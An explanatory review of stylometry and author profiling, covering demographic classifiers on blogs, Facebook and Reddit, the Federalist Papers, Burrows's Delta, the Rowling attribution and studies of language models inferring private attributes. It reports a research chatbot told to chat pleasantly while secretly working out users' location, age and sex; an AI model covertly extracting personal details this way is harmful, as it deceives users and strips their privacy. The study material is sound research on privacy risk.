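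### Blogs, learner essays and Facebook

In 2006 Jonathan Schler, Moshe Koppel, Shlomo Argamon and James Pennebaker published a study of age and gender in blogging. The blogs they gathered became one of the field's standard collections. *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, their page describing it, lists 8,240 bloggers aged 13 to 17, 8,086 aged 23 to 27 and 2,994 aged 33 to 47, with equal numbers of male and female bloggers in each group. The bloggers stated their own ages and genders. The study found differences in both style and content that were large enough to help determine an unknown blogger's age and gender.

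The same four researchers used these blogs for the paper by Argamon and colleagues, and added two collections of student essays to test native language and neuroticism, the tendency to worry. The table gives the share of writers they classified correctly, next to the majority-class baseline (always guessing the most common label):

| | Baseline | Style only | Content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
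| Gender (2 groups) | 50.0% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Age (3 groups) | 42.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.7% |
| Native language (5 groups) | 20.0% | 65.1% | 82.3% | 79.3% |
| Neuroticism (2 groups) | 50.0% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

On the blogs, women used more pronouns, and men used more determiners (words like "the" and "a") and prepositions. Teenagers wrote "dont" and "cant" without apostrophes. Content words also varied by age, with teenagers writing "school" and "bored", people in their twenties "apartment" and "office", and people in their thirties and forties "husband" and "children". Bamman and colleagues report that a 2007 analysis of the same blogs by the same research group raised the accuracy of gender predictions to 80.5%.

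The test was easier than guessing from an ordinary message because the average blogger supplied 7,250 words and the collection leaves out anyone aged 18 to 22 or 28 to 32. Argamon and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps may make age slightly easier to guess.

Guessing a writer's first language from their English is called native-language identification. It works because habits from one language carry over into another. Argamon and colleagues studied essays by university students from Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, France, Russia and Spain, 258 from each country. Speakers of the three Slavic languages tended to leave out "the", which their languages lack. French speakers overused "indeed" and Bulgarian speakers "however", presumably because their languages have common equivalents.

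Content words gave even higher accuracy, 82.3%, but this figure is misleading because the students wrote on assigned topics and their instructions may have differed between countries. Words that marked the Spanish essays included "restoration", "comedy" and "hardcastle", which suggests that the Spanish students were writing about English plays. Those words would not help identify a Spaniard writing about something else, such as a bad hotel. Wording can do about as well without clues from the topic. When the researchers counted spelling mistakes and other oddities together with style, accuracy rose above 80%. Later systems have also passed 80% with eleven native languages to choose from, where random guessing would be right 9% of the time.

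The personality result comes from only 198 psychology students, who each spent 20 minutes writing down whatever came to mind. Argamon and colleagues kept the third with the highest scores on a neuroticism questionnaire and the third with the lowest, and dropped the rest. A classifier based on writing style put 65.7% of the remaining students in the correct group. The researchers compare this with studies in which close friends guessed right 69% of the time. But a classifier for real use would also have to classify the people in the middle, who are the hardest to place.

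*Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) covered a much larger sample of 74,859 Facebook users who had volunteered their status updates. Most had also taken a personality questionnaire. Each had written at least 1,000 words, and the average was 4,129. The researchers trained their models on three quarters of the volunteers and tested them on the rest.

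Their classifier got gender right for 91.9% of people, compared with about 62% for always guessing "woman". For age, the correlation-like measure R was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. Squaring R gives the share of the variation the predictions account for, about 71% for age. For the five personality traits, R ran from 0.31 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.42 for openness, or about 10% to 18% of the variation. A person's posts therefore gave a good idea of their age but only a rough idea of how anxious or outgoing they were.

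Much of the improvement came from deriving the features from the data. Psychologists had usually counted words in predefined categories, such as "family" or "anger". With those categories, Schwartz and colleagues predicted gender with 78.4% accuracy. Adding single words, short phrases and automatically grouped topics raised the accuracy further. This approach needs a lot of people. In a random sample of 500 volunteers, only seven words or phrases had a statistically reliable link to gender, compared with 13,152 among 50,000 volunteers.

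The phrases that pointed most strongly to men included "my wife" and "my girlfriend", and those for women included "husband" and "boyfriend". A reader can guess a writer's gender from these words without knowing anything about how men and women write, though the guess will be wrong for many gay men and lesbians. Similarly, "homework" pointed to the youngest age group and "semester" to the next. The 91.9% figure is a fair measure of what a Facebook history reveals, but it doesn't show how much the writer's wording contributed.

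### Reddit comments in 2026

In *Hidden Signals in Language*, published in April 2026, Agarwalla and Sayer tested how much simple classifiers could infer about writers from embeddings of short texts. They used PANDORA, a collection of comments by Reddit users who had stated their age, gender, country or personality type. The types come from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people on four scales, such as introverted or extraverted. The classifiers were logistic regression and decision trees, which sort texts through a series of yes-or-no questions. The final run covered more than a million comments.

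The researchers scored each trait by macro F1, the unweighted average of the two groups' F1 scores. They subtracted the majority-class baseline and called the difference the lift. Averaged over the forums they tested, the lift was 0.254 for being female, 0.248 for being American and 0.242 for being under 25. The lift was lower for the four personality traits, between 0.204 and 0.226.

These numbers make the results look better than they are. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, always answering "man" gives a macro F1 of 0.33, while tossing a coin gives 0.50, a lift of 0.17. A lift of 0.25 corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.58, which is only modestly better than the coin. Some samples were unbalanced, so the published averages can't be converted exactly. A weak result would not be surprising, since one comment contains far less text than a Facebook history.

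Demographic traits rank above personality here, as they did in the Facebook results, but the gaps are small. Agarwalla and Sayer had too much data to try every combination of trait and forum, so they searched for promising ones and reported only those. They also left self-disclosures in the data, such as "I'm a single male," which they mention as the kind of remark that appears in forums about money. They describe no step to prevent one person's comments from appearing in both the training and test data, and such overlap could have raised the scores for every trait.

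Their comparison of forums is more informative. Gender wasn't especially easy to predict in forums about feminism, nor was personality in a forum for one of the Myers-Briggs types. Predictions were more accurate in two forums where people argue at length, one about basic income and one about religion. One explanation is that a shared subject removes the easiest clue. If everyone in a forum is discussing feminism, the classifier can't use an interest in feminism to tell women from men.

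### The topic problem

A classifier can learn a group's usual topics without learning its writing style. It will then do well on new writers who discuss the same topics, but badly when the topics change. On the blogs, for example, "school" and "bored" were signs of a teenager. If the third-grade teacher from Pennsylvania writes that her class was bored and that the school has run out of glue sticks, a classifier trained on those blogs may label her a teenager.

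Researchers can check for the influence of topic by counting only function words, having everyone write about the same thing, or training a model on some topics and testing it on others. In *Language as a fingerprint*, Rocca and Yarkoni (2022) trained a small language model on Reddit posts from a collection covering more than 1.7 million users. The model had to pick which of two posts came from the same person as a third, and they compared results with and without a shared forum. This task matches individuals rather than placing them in groups, but the topic problem is the same.

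The model was right 92% of the time when the matching posts came from the same forum and 83% of the time when they didn't. With up to ten of the person's posts instead of one, it was right 95% and 91% of the time. Before this training, it had scored 80% and 66% with one post, so the training made it less dependent on subject. Some of its accuracy across forums could still come from subject matter, because a person may discuss the same video game in two different forums.

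Removing the content words doesn't fully solve the problem, because how often people use function words also depends on the kind of text. Bamman and colleagues describe a 2006 study of blogs in which Susan Herring and John Paolillo first found the usual pattern, with women using more pronouns and men more determiners. When they separated diary blogs from blogs that mainly linked to other sites, the gender differences disappeared within each kind. Women were more likely to keep diaries, and diaries use "I" and "me" often, regardless of the writer's gender.

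In *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*, Gracheva (2023) makes the same comparison with more kinds of text. The data are 736 texts from 112 students at Aston University in Birmingham, England. They include essays, emails, text messages, business memos, spoken interviews, picture descriptions and campus reviews. Gracheva used a statistical method to group grammatical features whose frequencies rise and fall together into four scales. One scale runs from texts with many contractions and clauses joined by "and" to texts with long words and strings of nouns.

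A text's register, such as memo or interview, accounted for 76% to 79% of the variation on three of the four grammatical scales and 38% on the fourth. Age and gender accounted for at most 0.1% on any of them. When Gracheva looked within a single register, such as text messages, neither age nor gender predicted where a text would fall on the scales.

This was a weak test for age because the students Gracheva compared by age were between 19 and 23, too narrow a range to expect much difference in their emails. The gender comparison had 90 women and only 20 men. The scales also describe grammar and leave out most vocabulary, including the emoticons and slang that help classifiers on social media.

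The finding is also compatible with 92% accuracy on Facebook because Gracheva's scales capture the largest differences between texts, which turn out to be differences of register. A classifier uses any differences between men and women, however little of the total variation they account for, and adds up thousands of them over thousands of words. Gracheva's results are therefore stronger evidence against general claims such as "men write more informatively" than against classifiers. They are also a reason for caution when a classifier trained on one kind of writing is used on another, since the change of register could easily obscure the small differences it relies on.

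### People who don't write like their group

Bamman and colleagues built an accurate gender classifier mainly to study its mistakes. They collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 people in the United States and assigned each person a gender from their first name, using Social Security records. Logistic regression on the 10,000 most common words correctly predicted the assigned gender for 88.0% of people, compared with 56% for always guessing "man".

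They then had a computer group people by the words they used, without using the gender labels. Most clusters were clearly skewed towards one gender, but their wording didn't always match the overall pattern for that gender. Women in the whole sample used fewer dictionary words than men and more spellings like "yayyy". But in the cluster with the largest share of women (90%), people used more dictionary words than men overall and fewer such spellings. Their most typical word was "hubs", for husband, and the researchers suggest that they may have been older. In the mostly male clusters about sports or politics, women named people and organizations about as often as the men in those clusters, and more often than men overall.

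So there may be no single female way of writing for a classifier to learn. A classifier trained on the label "woman" averages over several groups that write differently, and its weights will suit the largest group best. It can still score well overall, but it is more likely to misclassify a woman who tweets about basketball than that score suggests.

Bamman and colleagues also found that the classifier's errors were related to whom people regularly exchanged messages with. On average, 58% of women's contacts were female. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose language the classifier rated most typically female, and 40% for the tenth it rated least so. Men showed the same pattern. People may adapt to the friends they write to or choose friends who share their interests, and the study can't separate these explanations. Either way, the errors aren't random, so more text wouldn't average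 them out. If a man consistently writes in a way the classifier associates with women, more of his writing will probably make the classifier more confident that he is a woman.

Nguyen and colleagues asked visitors to a Dutch website to read 20 to 40 tweets by one of 200 Twitter users and guess the writer's age and gender. They collected 41,989 usable guesses, about 210 for each writer. Visitors who made at least seven guesses were right about gender 71% of the time on average, and the researchers' classifier was right 69% of the time. The majority guess among all visitors was right for 84% of the writers.

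Both the crowd and the classifier were wrong about 21 of the 200 writers (10.5%). Most players (77%) took one 16-year-old boy for a girl. His tweets were full of hearts and affectionate messages, and his account showed that he mostly talked to female friends. Nguyen and colleagues argue that language expresses a social identity, which needn't match a person's sex or date of birth. They doubt that any system working from text alone can do much better than the crowd.

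The Facebook study, published a year earlier, had already reached 91.9% accuracy, so the crowd's 84% isn't a firm upper limit. Its classifier had thousands of words per person and could use patterns that human readers don't notice, but it still misclassified about one person in twelve.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish age in years from social age, which depends on events such as leaving school, starting work or having children. Two 25-year-olds can be at quite different life stages, and their language may reflect those stages more than their age in years. The players also tended to guess that older writers were younger than they were. Part of the reason may be that they assumed people on Twitter were young. That assumption would have been right for most of the 200 writers, of whom 121 were under 20, but wrong for the 32 who were 40 or over.

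## How stylometry identifies an author

A person who writes unlike others of their age or gender can mislead a classifier and still be easy to recognize. Most players took the 16-year-old boy for a girl, but someone with a few hundred of his tweets could look for the same mixture of phrases and spellings in an anonymous account. Authorship attribution relies on this consistency and doesn't require knowing the candidates' age, gender or home.

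### Why function words are useful

Function words are useful partly because they are frequent. A 1,000-word letter may contain "the" sixty times, which is enough to estimate a rate, while a regional term like "devil strip" will probably not appear. Function words also depend less on the topic than nouns and verbs do, and writers seldom think about them. In *Rowling and "Galbraith"* (2013), the computer scientist Patrick Juola notes that a salad fork can be "to the left", "on the left", "at the left" or "to the left side" of the plate. He knows of no social group that prefers one of these, but individuals tend to settle on one. Juola wrote in Scientific American that people pay little attention to such words as long as they understand the sentence.

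The weakest of the three claims is that writers can't control these words. Nini (2023) points out in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis* that the evidence for unconscious processing comes from reading and may not apply to writing. Someone revising an essay reads every "of" several times, and someone trying to disguise their style can change some of these words. Nini still ranks function-word counts among the most successful methods. The main alternative is counting sequences of two to four characters, which seems to work partly because the sequences include function words and grammatical endings.

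### The Federalist Papers

Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published the *Federalist* essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison were slow to say who had written which essays, probably because some of the arguments contradicted positions they took later. The lists that eventually appeared disagreed about 12 of the 77 essays. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) tried to determine who wrote those 12 by counting words.

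Hamilton and Madison wrote very similar prose. Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Words tied to a topic didn't help tell them apart either, because their rates changed from essay to essay. Hamilton never used "war" in 23 of the 48 papers that Mosteller and Wallace examined, but used it at least 14 times per 1,000 words in another. The rate of "upon" varied far less. Hamilton used it about three times per 1,000 words, about 18 times as often as Madison.

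Mosteller and Wallace turned such rates into odds with Bayes' rule, treating the two men as the only possible authors. If a writer uses a word at a constant rate, and each use is independent of the others, the number of uses in a text follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one word is then:

ln(likelihood ratio) = x ln(H/M) − w(H − M)

Here x is the word's count in the disputed text, w is the length of the text in thousands of words, and H and M are Hamilton's and Madison's rates per thousand. Suppose a 2,000-word essay contains no "upon". The first term is zero and the second is −2 × (3 − 1/6), or about −5.7, which corresponds to odds of about 290 to 1 in Madison's favor. A single "upon" would reduce the odds to about 16 to 1. The absence of "upon" is strong evidence because Hamilton could hardly write 2,000 words without it, whereas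 the absence of "devil strip" was weak evidence because most people in Ohio never write it.

Mosteller and Wallace added up these logarithms for 30 words. With that much evidence, the initial odds matter very little. A likelihood ratio of a million to one for Madison would move a historian from 1,000 to 1 for Hamilton to 1,000 to 1 for Madison.

Mosteller and Wallace's assumption about how a writer's rates vary mattered much more. Writers use a word more in some essays than in others, so the Poisson formula, which assumes a constant rate, makes the evidence look too strong. They preferred a distribution that lets a writer's rate change between texts. For one paper that Hamilton is known to have written, going back to the Poisson formula multiplied the odds by more than 22,000. Both formulas pointed to the same author, but anyone quoting the Poisson odds would have been far too confident.

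With the preferred distribution, the method favored the right man for all 98 papers of known authorship and Madison for all 12 disputed ones. The 98 were an easy test because Mosteller and Wallace had also used them to estimate the word rates. In a simpler analysis, they ran a fairer test by choosing and weighting the words on half of the known papers and trying them on the rest. The two men's scores still didn't overlap, but the gap between their averages shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5. "Upon" worked as well as before. The gap for a group of more meaningful words, including "innovation", "language" and "vigor", fell from 2.7 standard deviations to 0.9, as one would expect if those words had reflected the topics of the essays used to choose them.

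The weakest of the 12 results was for essay No. 55, where the odds for Madison were a few hundred to one before final adjustments. Time magazine reported them as 80 to 1. All these odds compare Madison only with Hamilton, so they would not be evidence against a third writer who also avoided "upon". Historical records ruled out a third writer.

### Burrows's Delta

A simpler method, which works for any number of candidates, is to measure how far each one's writing is from the disputed text. The standard measure is Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. The analyst takes the most frequent words in a collection of texts and standardizes each word's rate:

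z = (rate in this text − average rate in the collection) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rate usually varies between texts, so a z of 1 means that the text uses the word more than average by a typical amount. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the standardized rates of two texts, A and B, over N words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Suppose a school receives an anonymous complaint and suspects two teachers. The table gives invented rates per 1,000 words, with z in brackets:

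| | Average | Standard deviation | Complaint | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60 | 10 | 70 (1.0) | 60 (0.0) | 68 (0.8) |
| "to" | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 26 (−0.8) | 28 (−0.4) |
| "but" | 5 | 2 | 8 (1.5) | 7 (1.0) | 3 (−1.0) |

Δ(complaint, Teacher A) = (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.57

Δ(complaint, Teacher B) = (0.2 + 0.6 + 2.5) / 3 = 1.10

Teacher A is closer. Without standardizing, the differences would add up to 12 for Teacher A and 10 for Teacher B, so the school would suspect Teacher B instead. "The" would dominate the totals because it is common, even though a difference of ten in "the" is no more unusual than a difference of two in "but".

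A real analysis uses hundreds or thousands of words. Nini describes experiments in which Evert and colleagues replaced every z with +1 (above average), 0 (near average) or −1 (below average). This improved several versions of Delta until they almost matched the best one. An author therefore seems to be recognizable from the whole pattern of words they use more or less than other people, even if none of those habits is striking. Delta also needs samples from a similar register. If the school had only Teacher A's text messages, a low or high Delta would be hard to interpret.

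### When the author may not be on the list

Delta ranks the candidates, so one of them always comes first. In the example, Teacher A comes first even if a parent wrote the complaint. This doesn't matter with a closed set of candidates, which is known to include the author. With an open set, where the author may be missing, the analyst also has to decide how small a candidate's Delta must be to count as a match.

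No single cutoff suits every case, because Delta depends on the length of the texts, the occasion and how much a particular writer varies, and the analyst has no samples from most of the people who could have written the complaint. Longer lists of candidates make errors more likely. If a cutoff wrongly accepts 1% of people who didn't write a text, a list of 1,000 such people will produce about ten false matches. Identification also gets harder as a closed list grows, but that list includes the true author, who can be compared with the other candidates.

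Verification, which asks whether two texts share an author, has the same difficulty even with one candidate, because anyone else could have written the disputed text. One effective approach is the impostors method, which Nini compares to a lineup. The analyst adds texts by impostors, people who can't have written the disputed text, and repeats the comparison many times with random sets of impostors and features. The analyst accepts the candidate only if the candidate's writing is consistently closer to the disputed text than the impostors' writing is. The result depends heavily on the choice of impostors. If the disputed text is a formal complaint and the impostors wrote tweets, nearly anyone who writes formal letters would pass.

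### J.K. Rowling and "Robert Galbraith"

In July 2013 an anonymous Twitter user claimed that Robert Galbraith, the unknown author of a detective novel called *The Cuckoo's Calling*, was J.K. Rowling. *The Sunday Times* asked Juola to investigate. Juola compared the book with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and with one novel each by Ruth Rendell, P.D. James and Val McDermid, who served as impostors (Juola calls them distractors). Juola split *The Cuckoo's Calling* into 11 sections and found the closest novel for each section on four measures:

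| | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Four-character sequences | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling came first in only half of the 44 comparisons, and the character sequences, usually one of the most reliable measures, clearly favored McDermid. But Juola was impressed that only Rowling finished first or second on all four measures. A randomly chosen author would have an even chance of finishing in the top two out of four, so the chance of doing it four times would be 1 in 16. Juola admits that this assumes the measures are independent. They probably aren't, because the common words in a book also produce many of its character sequences and word pairs.

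Even at face value, the 1 in 16 figure corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most 16, not to the probability that someone else wrote the book. That probability also depends on how likely Rowling's authorship was before the test. If the tip had already made her authorship 50% likely, the test would raise the probability to at most about 94%. If Juola had instead picked Rowling from 1,000 equally plausible novelists, the test would raise it from 0.1% to at most about 1.6%.

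Juola concludes that Rowling was the most likely of four authors, but that another writer could have written like her by chance or on purpose. A complete mismatch would have effectively ruled her out, so the test could have refuted the tip more strongly than it confirmed it. The newspaper used the result when it asked Rowling's agent directly, and less than a day later Rowling confirmed through a spokesman that she had written the book. Juola remarks that if the author had been long dead, scholars could have argued about the same evidence for decades.

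Two years later, Juola's *The Rowling Case* (2015) proposed a standard procedure for such questions. The analyst starts with one named candidate, adds suitable distractor authors and runs several different tests, each of which could eliminate the candidate. This is meant to prevent cherry-picking, because researchers have proposed more than 1,000 sets of features, and an analyst could run dozens of tests and report only the one that gave the desired answer. Juola also describes a case with much higher stakes than a novelist's privacy, in which an asylum seeker who feared arrest and torture over anonymous newspaper articles had to show an American immigration court that he had written them.

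The choice of distractors also determines what a match means. Juola's distractors resembled Rowling in gender, dialect, genre and period. If they had been three American men who wrote westerns, Rowling might have been the closest match merely because she was British or had written a modern novel. Matching the distractors on those traits makes the remaining differences more likely to be personal.

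### Do authors differ in dialect or in register?

In *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, Grieve (2023) argues that differences in register explain why methods based on function words can identify authors. Grieve rejects the usual explanation for personal style, that everyone speaks a slightly different dialect, because it can't account for these methods. Sociolinguists compare variants such as "trunk" and "boot", but stylometry counts "the" and "of" as a share of all words, and neither word has an obvious alternative. Research on register uses such counts and explains them by what people are doing with language. Stories, for example, contain many past-tense verbs because they describe past events.

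Grieve tested this on 260 opinion columns from *The Daily Telegraph*, half by William Hague and half by Charles Moore. Both are white, upper-class British men of similar age who studied humanities at Oxford or Cambridge and wrote from a conservative standpoint. Grieve counted the 50 most common function words and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how the counts rise and fall together. The analysis did not use information about who wrote each column. On the strongest pattern, 94.6% of Hague's columns scored on one side of zero and 91.5% of Moore's on the other.

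Grieve then analyzed the same columns using 66 grammatical features that linguists use to study register. The main pattern again separated the two men, and the columns' scores on it had a correlation of 0.90 with their scores on the earlier pattern, ignoring the arbitrary sign. This time the pattern was easy to interpret. Moore told more stories, with past-tense verbs, "he", "she" and reported speech. Hague explained and argued more, with long noun phrases and predictions about what "will" happen. The function words fit this interpretation, since "was", "he" and "I" pointed to Moore and "to", "will" and "be" to Hague.

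Grieve's study is good evidence that register can be enough to tell two writers apart, but weaker evidence that dialect seldom helps, because Grieve chose two men, Moore and Hague, whose dialects should be nearly the same. The two analyses also share some features, such as "it", which would make their results agree to some extent. One difference between the men may be dialectal, since Moore used "which" as a relative pronoun 66 times and Hague nine times. Grieve calls for more research, including on how individuals vary their register.

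The columns show that a method can identify a writer without revealing much about their group. Hague and Moore would give almost the same answers on a demographic questionnaire, so gender, class, nationality or generation can't explain the differences in their writing. Using the same words to guess a writer's group could even mislead. In the blog study described earlier, women used more pronouns and men more prepositions. Moore uses more pronouns than Hague, and Hague uses more prepositional phrases. A classifier relying on that pattern would therefore rate Moore as more feminine than Hague because of Moore's fondness for anecdotes.

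Identifying a person isn't completely separate from identifying their group, however. In *IDIOLEX*, Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a single system to do both in Spanish and, separately, in Arabic. Using Reddit comments from regional forums, they taught it to rate two sentences by the same person as most alike, two by different people in the same forum as less alike, and sentences from different regions as least alike. With some further training, the Spanish version reached an F1 score of 0.85 at identifying national varieties. It also named the author of a single sentence 38% of the time in a test where "unknown" could be the right answer. A comparable language model without the Reddit training scored 0.80 and 28%. The improvement on both tasks suggests that some of the same features help identify both the person and the group. That is plausible for a word like "lorry",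 which narrows down the country and, on a mostly American forum, the person too.

A style that reveals nothing about a writer's social group does little to hide that group once someone has recognized the writer. For example, anyone who knew that a column was Moore's could look up his age and education.

### What current systems can do

Neural networks now learn useful features themselves. The broadest recent test, *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, September 2026), covers 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages and nine genres. The paper tested 47 neural models, which convert each text into an embedding, and three older methods. For each of about 21,000 texts, a model had to search a pool of 21,808 others for one by the same person.

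The best model ranked a text by the right person among its top five in 25.8% of searches, while random picks would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. An older method, which compares sequences of three to five characters and gives more weight to rare ones, succeeded in 19.7%, so the neural models' lead was fairly modest.

The average combines very different scores across genres. The best score was 8.8% for media reviews, 23.6% for social media, 31.1% for news and 83.8% for research papers. Subject matter probably explains part of the high score for research papers, since scientists often write several papers on the same problem. The best score for literature was 53.8%, but Huang and colleagues split long documents into pieces, so some matches could be between two parts of the same book.

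Length made a similar difference. Success rose from 18.7% for texts of up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to 22.0% for 11 to 100 tokens, 43.9% for 101 to 500 and 54.3% for longer texts. The genres differ in typical length, so the comparisons by genre and by length may partly reflect the same effect. Together they still suggest that one short post is much harder to match than an essay.

In the verification part of the test, the best model had an equal error rate of 7.6%. At the cutoff where the two error rates are equal, it wrongly accepted 7.6% of pairs by different people and wrongly rejected 7.6% of pairs by the same person. Applied to the whole pool, though, that error rate would produce about 1,650 false matches for every text, alongside one or two true ones. Many of the test pairs were easy to reject because the two texts were in different languages or genres.

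AuthBench is easier than a real open-set search in one respect, because the pool always contains something by the right author. But its results also understate what is possible, because Huang and colleagues used general-purpose models without training them to recognize authors. The largest had only about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and leading commercial models are much larger.

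A smaller study, *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, October 2026), examined what a model needs to know about each candidate author. It tested three open models of modest size on blog posts. When the models were given only anonymous labels for the candidates, the best one was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with 15. These figures are close to chance (33.3% and 6.7%), as expected, because a label contains no information about style.

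Habib and colleagues gave models one writing sample from each of ten authors, and the best model identified the right author 43.3% of the time. When they replaced the samples with short descriptions of each author's style, the best result fell to 33.3%. This drop is unsurprising, because a description such as "informal, with short sentences" fits many people.

Habib and colleagues also tried style embeddings, which describe a text with 768 numbers, each an estimate of whether the text has some quality, such as simple language or a negative tone. Choosing the author with the most similar embedding was correct 36.6% of the time. A two-stage version, which first reduced the list to two authors and then compared them on selected qualities, reached 56.6%. But the test used only 30 posts, so the lead over writing samples amounts to four posts, and they picked the best settings using those same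 posts. In the best run, the second stage chose correctly every time the true author was among the final two, which is unlikely to happen again with new posts.

The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as how authors are represented. With the same writing samples and instructions, the three models' accuracy differed by up to 36.6 percentage points. Habib and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4, a much larger commercial model, reached a weighted F1 of 0.84 given a writing sample from each candidate. Some language models can now name certain writers without a list of candidates.

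## How language models guess attributes from posts and essays

Language models learn to recognize groups of writers without needing texts labeled with the writers' ages or home towns. In the main stage of training, a model predicts each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Who is writing changes which words are likely to come next, so a model that picks up clues about the writer makes better predictions.

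The home-repair forum can show how this works. Suppose that 25% of northeast Ohioans who write "my car needs" continue with "washed", compared with 5% of other writers. Without any clue to where the writer lives, the best prediction uses the base rate of 3%:

probability of "washed" = 0.03 × 0.25 + 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 5.6%

If the writer mentioned a "devil strip" two sentences earlier, the chance that they live in northeast Ohio is 38%, and the prediction should change (treating the two phrases as independent):

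probability of "washed" = 0.38 × 0.25 + 0.62 × 0.05 ≈ 12.6%

The usual penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token. When the next word is "washed", the better-informed prediction cuts the penalty from 2.9 to 2.1. The penalty is slightly higher when the next word is something else, but lower on average.

Many words vary together by region, age or education, so tracking the writer's probable background may be an efficient way for a model to predict them all. A model could instead learn separate associations, such as that "devil strip" makes "washed" more likely, without connecting either to Ohio.

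*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained separately on the works of eight authors to predict the next word captured patterns specific to each author. When the researchers kept only the function words, the models still captured these patterns reliably for five of the eight. They did so for six authors with only content words, and for three with only the sequence of parts of speech.

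A user can ask a single language model to guess a writer's age, job or city, whereas a classifier trained to guess gender can guess only gender. The language model can do this because its training text includes many posts whose writers mention such details. It can also draw on general knowledge. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 facts from American census records, such as a person's occupation and area. GPT-4 guessed birthplace, income and gender almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 such records.

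Specialized training isn't necessarily an advantage in guessing attributes from text. In a 2018 competition to guess the gender of Twitter users from 100 tweets each, the best text-only system for English was right 82.2% of the time after training on 3,000 labelled users. Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 without that training, and it was right for 1,715 of 1,900 users, or 90.3%. The gap is large, although the two figures come from different users because Staab and colleagues couldn't get the competition's test set.

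### The Reddit study

In their main experiment, Staab and colleagues used 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They chose comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something personal, such as those for cities, professions or new parents. They then tested nine language models on eight attributes. In the instructions, they described the task as a guessing game and asked for step-by-step reasoning and three guesses for each attribute, in order.

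GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Larger models generally did better. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored 51% and the largest 66%.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 2 options |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | free text |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 4 options |
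| Current location | 86.2% | free text |
| Age | 78.3% | usually within five years |
| Occupation | 71.6% | free text |
| Education | 67.8% | 6 options |
| Income | 62.5% | 5 options |

The three-guess figure flatters the model on some attributes, since three guesses at one of two sexes can hardly miss.

The "correct" answers were guesses. Staab and colleagues read every profile, wrote down what they could infer, and rated how certain they were, but they never asked the Reddit users. If a labeller and GPT-4 both mistook a woman for a man because she wrote about car repairs, GPT-4's answer would count as correct. The labellers did have advantages over GPT-4, because they could search the web and see which forum each comment came from. GPT-4 was given only the comments and their dates.

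The researchers also dropped labels they weren't at least "quite certain" of, leaving 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The test therefore covers only the cases, about a quarter of the total, that a person could answer fairly confidently. GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy doesn't measure how often it could correctly guess, say, the income of a Reddit user picked at random.

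The result is much stronger as a measure of how well GPT-4 matches a careful human reader. A second labeller checked about a quarter of the data, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels (90%) where both were reasonably certain. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the labellers nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

Two people spent about 112 hours on the labelling, which would have cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, so Staab and colleagues describe it as 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. This slightly overstates GPT-4's advantage, because the program ran eight requests at once and the people also had to rate each label's difficulty.

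Staab and colleagues also tested a chatbot designed to draw out personal information. They told GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly working out where the user lived and the user's age and sex. For ethical reasons, they had GPT-4 play the users too, with instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 60.3% of the time for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. Real people may be more or less guarded than a model playing a talkative Reddit user.

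### A comment from Singapore

Staab and colleagues published invented comments that closely resemble real ones. In one of them, the writer tells young men in military service to take a seat without worrying about people who might complain. The correct location is Singapore. The comment contains several clues:

| Clue | Type | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "la" and "leh" at the end of sentences | Wording | Singapore or Malaysia |
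| "its alright one", with "one" added for emphasis | Wording | Singapore or Malaysia |
| "kaypoh", where others might write "nosy" | Wording | Singapore or Malaysia |
| "ns guys", men doing national service | Fact about a place | A country with national service, such as Singapore |
| "hawker center", a food court with many stalls | Mostly a fact about a place | Singapore or Malaysia |
| "stompers", people who post on the website Stomp | Fact about a place | Singapore |
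| A wish that "we" were still part of Malaysia | Fact about a place | Singapore, which left Malaysia in 1965 |

Wording such as "la", "leh" and "kaypoh" narrows the location to Singapore or Malaysia, whose varieties of English share these features. The mention of Stomp and the remark about Malaysia point to Singapore, and a reader could have guessed it from them even if the complaint had been in standard English. Without those details, for example in a complaint about the weather with the same wording, Malaysia would have been a serious possibility.

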